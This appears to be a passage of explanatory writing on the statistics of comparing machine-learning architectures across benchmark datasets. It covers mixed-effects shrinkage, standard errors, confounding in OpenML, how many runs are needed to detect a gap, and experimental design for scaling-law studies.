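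Mixed-effects models use the data more fully. They estimate the average gap between A and B and also how much the gap varies from dataset to dataset, with standard deviation τ. For a dataset with n pairs of runs, the estimate is

average gap + [nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)] × (observed gap − average gap),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference within one pair. Suppose A leads by one point on average but by four points on a new dataset with only two pairs. If τ is 1 and σ is 2, the weight in brackets is 2/6, so the estimated lead on the new dataset is two points. With more pairs, the estimate would move closer to four.

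The number of datasets in a database limits how precisely we can estimate the average gap between two architectures on datasets that nobody has tried. With J datasets and n runs on each, the standard error of the average gap is √(τ²/J + σ²/(nJ)), where τ is the standard deviation of the gap across datasets and σ is its standard deviation across runs on one dataset. More runs on the same datasets reduce only the second term. If τ is 1 point and J is 4, the standard error never falls below half a point, and halving that minimum takes 16 datasets.

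This calculation assumes the datasets are like random draws from the ones people care about. OpenML breaks that assumption because many of its datasets are near-copies of each other. A mixed-effects model that treats dataset difficulty as random also assumes difficulty is unrelated to which architecture people chose to run, which is false in the example with A and B. When datasets have few runs, the model underestimates the differences between them and removes only some of the confounding. Giving each dataset its own freely estimated difficulty avoids this, but neither version can adjust for tuning that nobody recorded.

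New runs can supply what the database lacks. If σ is one point for a single run, detecting a two-point gap takes about 15.7 × (1/2)² ≈ 4 runs of each architecture on each dataset. With two architectures and two datasets, that makes sixteen runs, which could answer a question that 200 contributed runs leave open if the dataset labels are missing or the architectures never ran on the same data. Testing whether A's lead is two points larger on one dataset than on the other takes about twice as many runs, because each lead has its own noise. Before combining new runs with stored ones, researchers can repeat one or two of the old runs to check that the software and scoring still match.

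Researchers can also choose the most informative runs in advance. Kricheli and colleagues' test needs only the planned token-to-parameter ratios and a rough value for one exponent. Ruan and colleagues used a method from experimental design to choose models for testing, and 12 models chosen this way gave about the same trends as all 47. Both methods assume that the law has the right form, and neither can detect that it is wrong at a scale nobody has tried.

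New runs also take too much compute at large scale. Zhao and colleagues trained only 13 configurations with 3 billion parameters, and each run took about three days on two servers.
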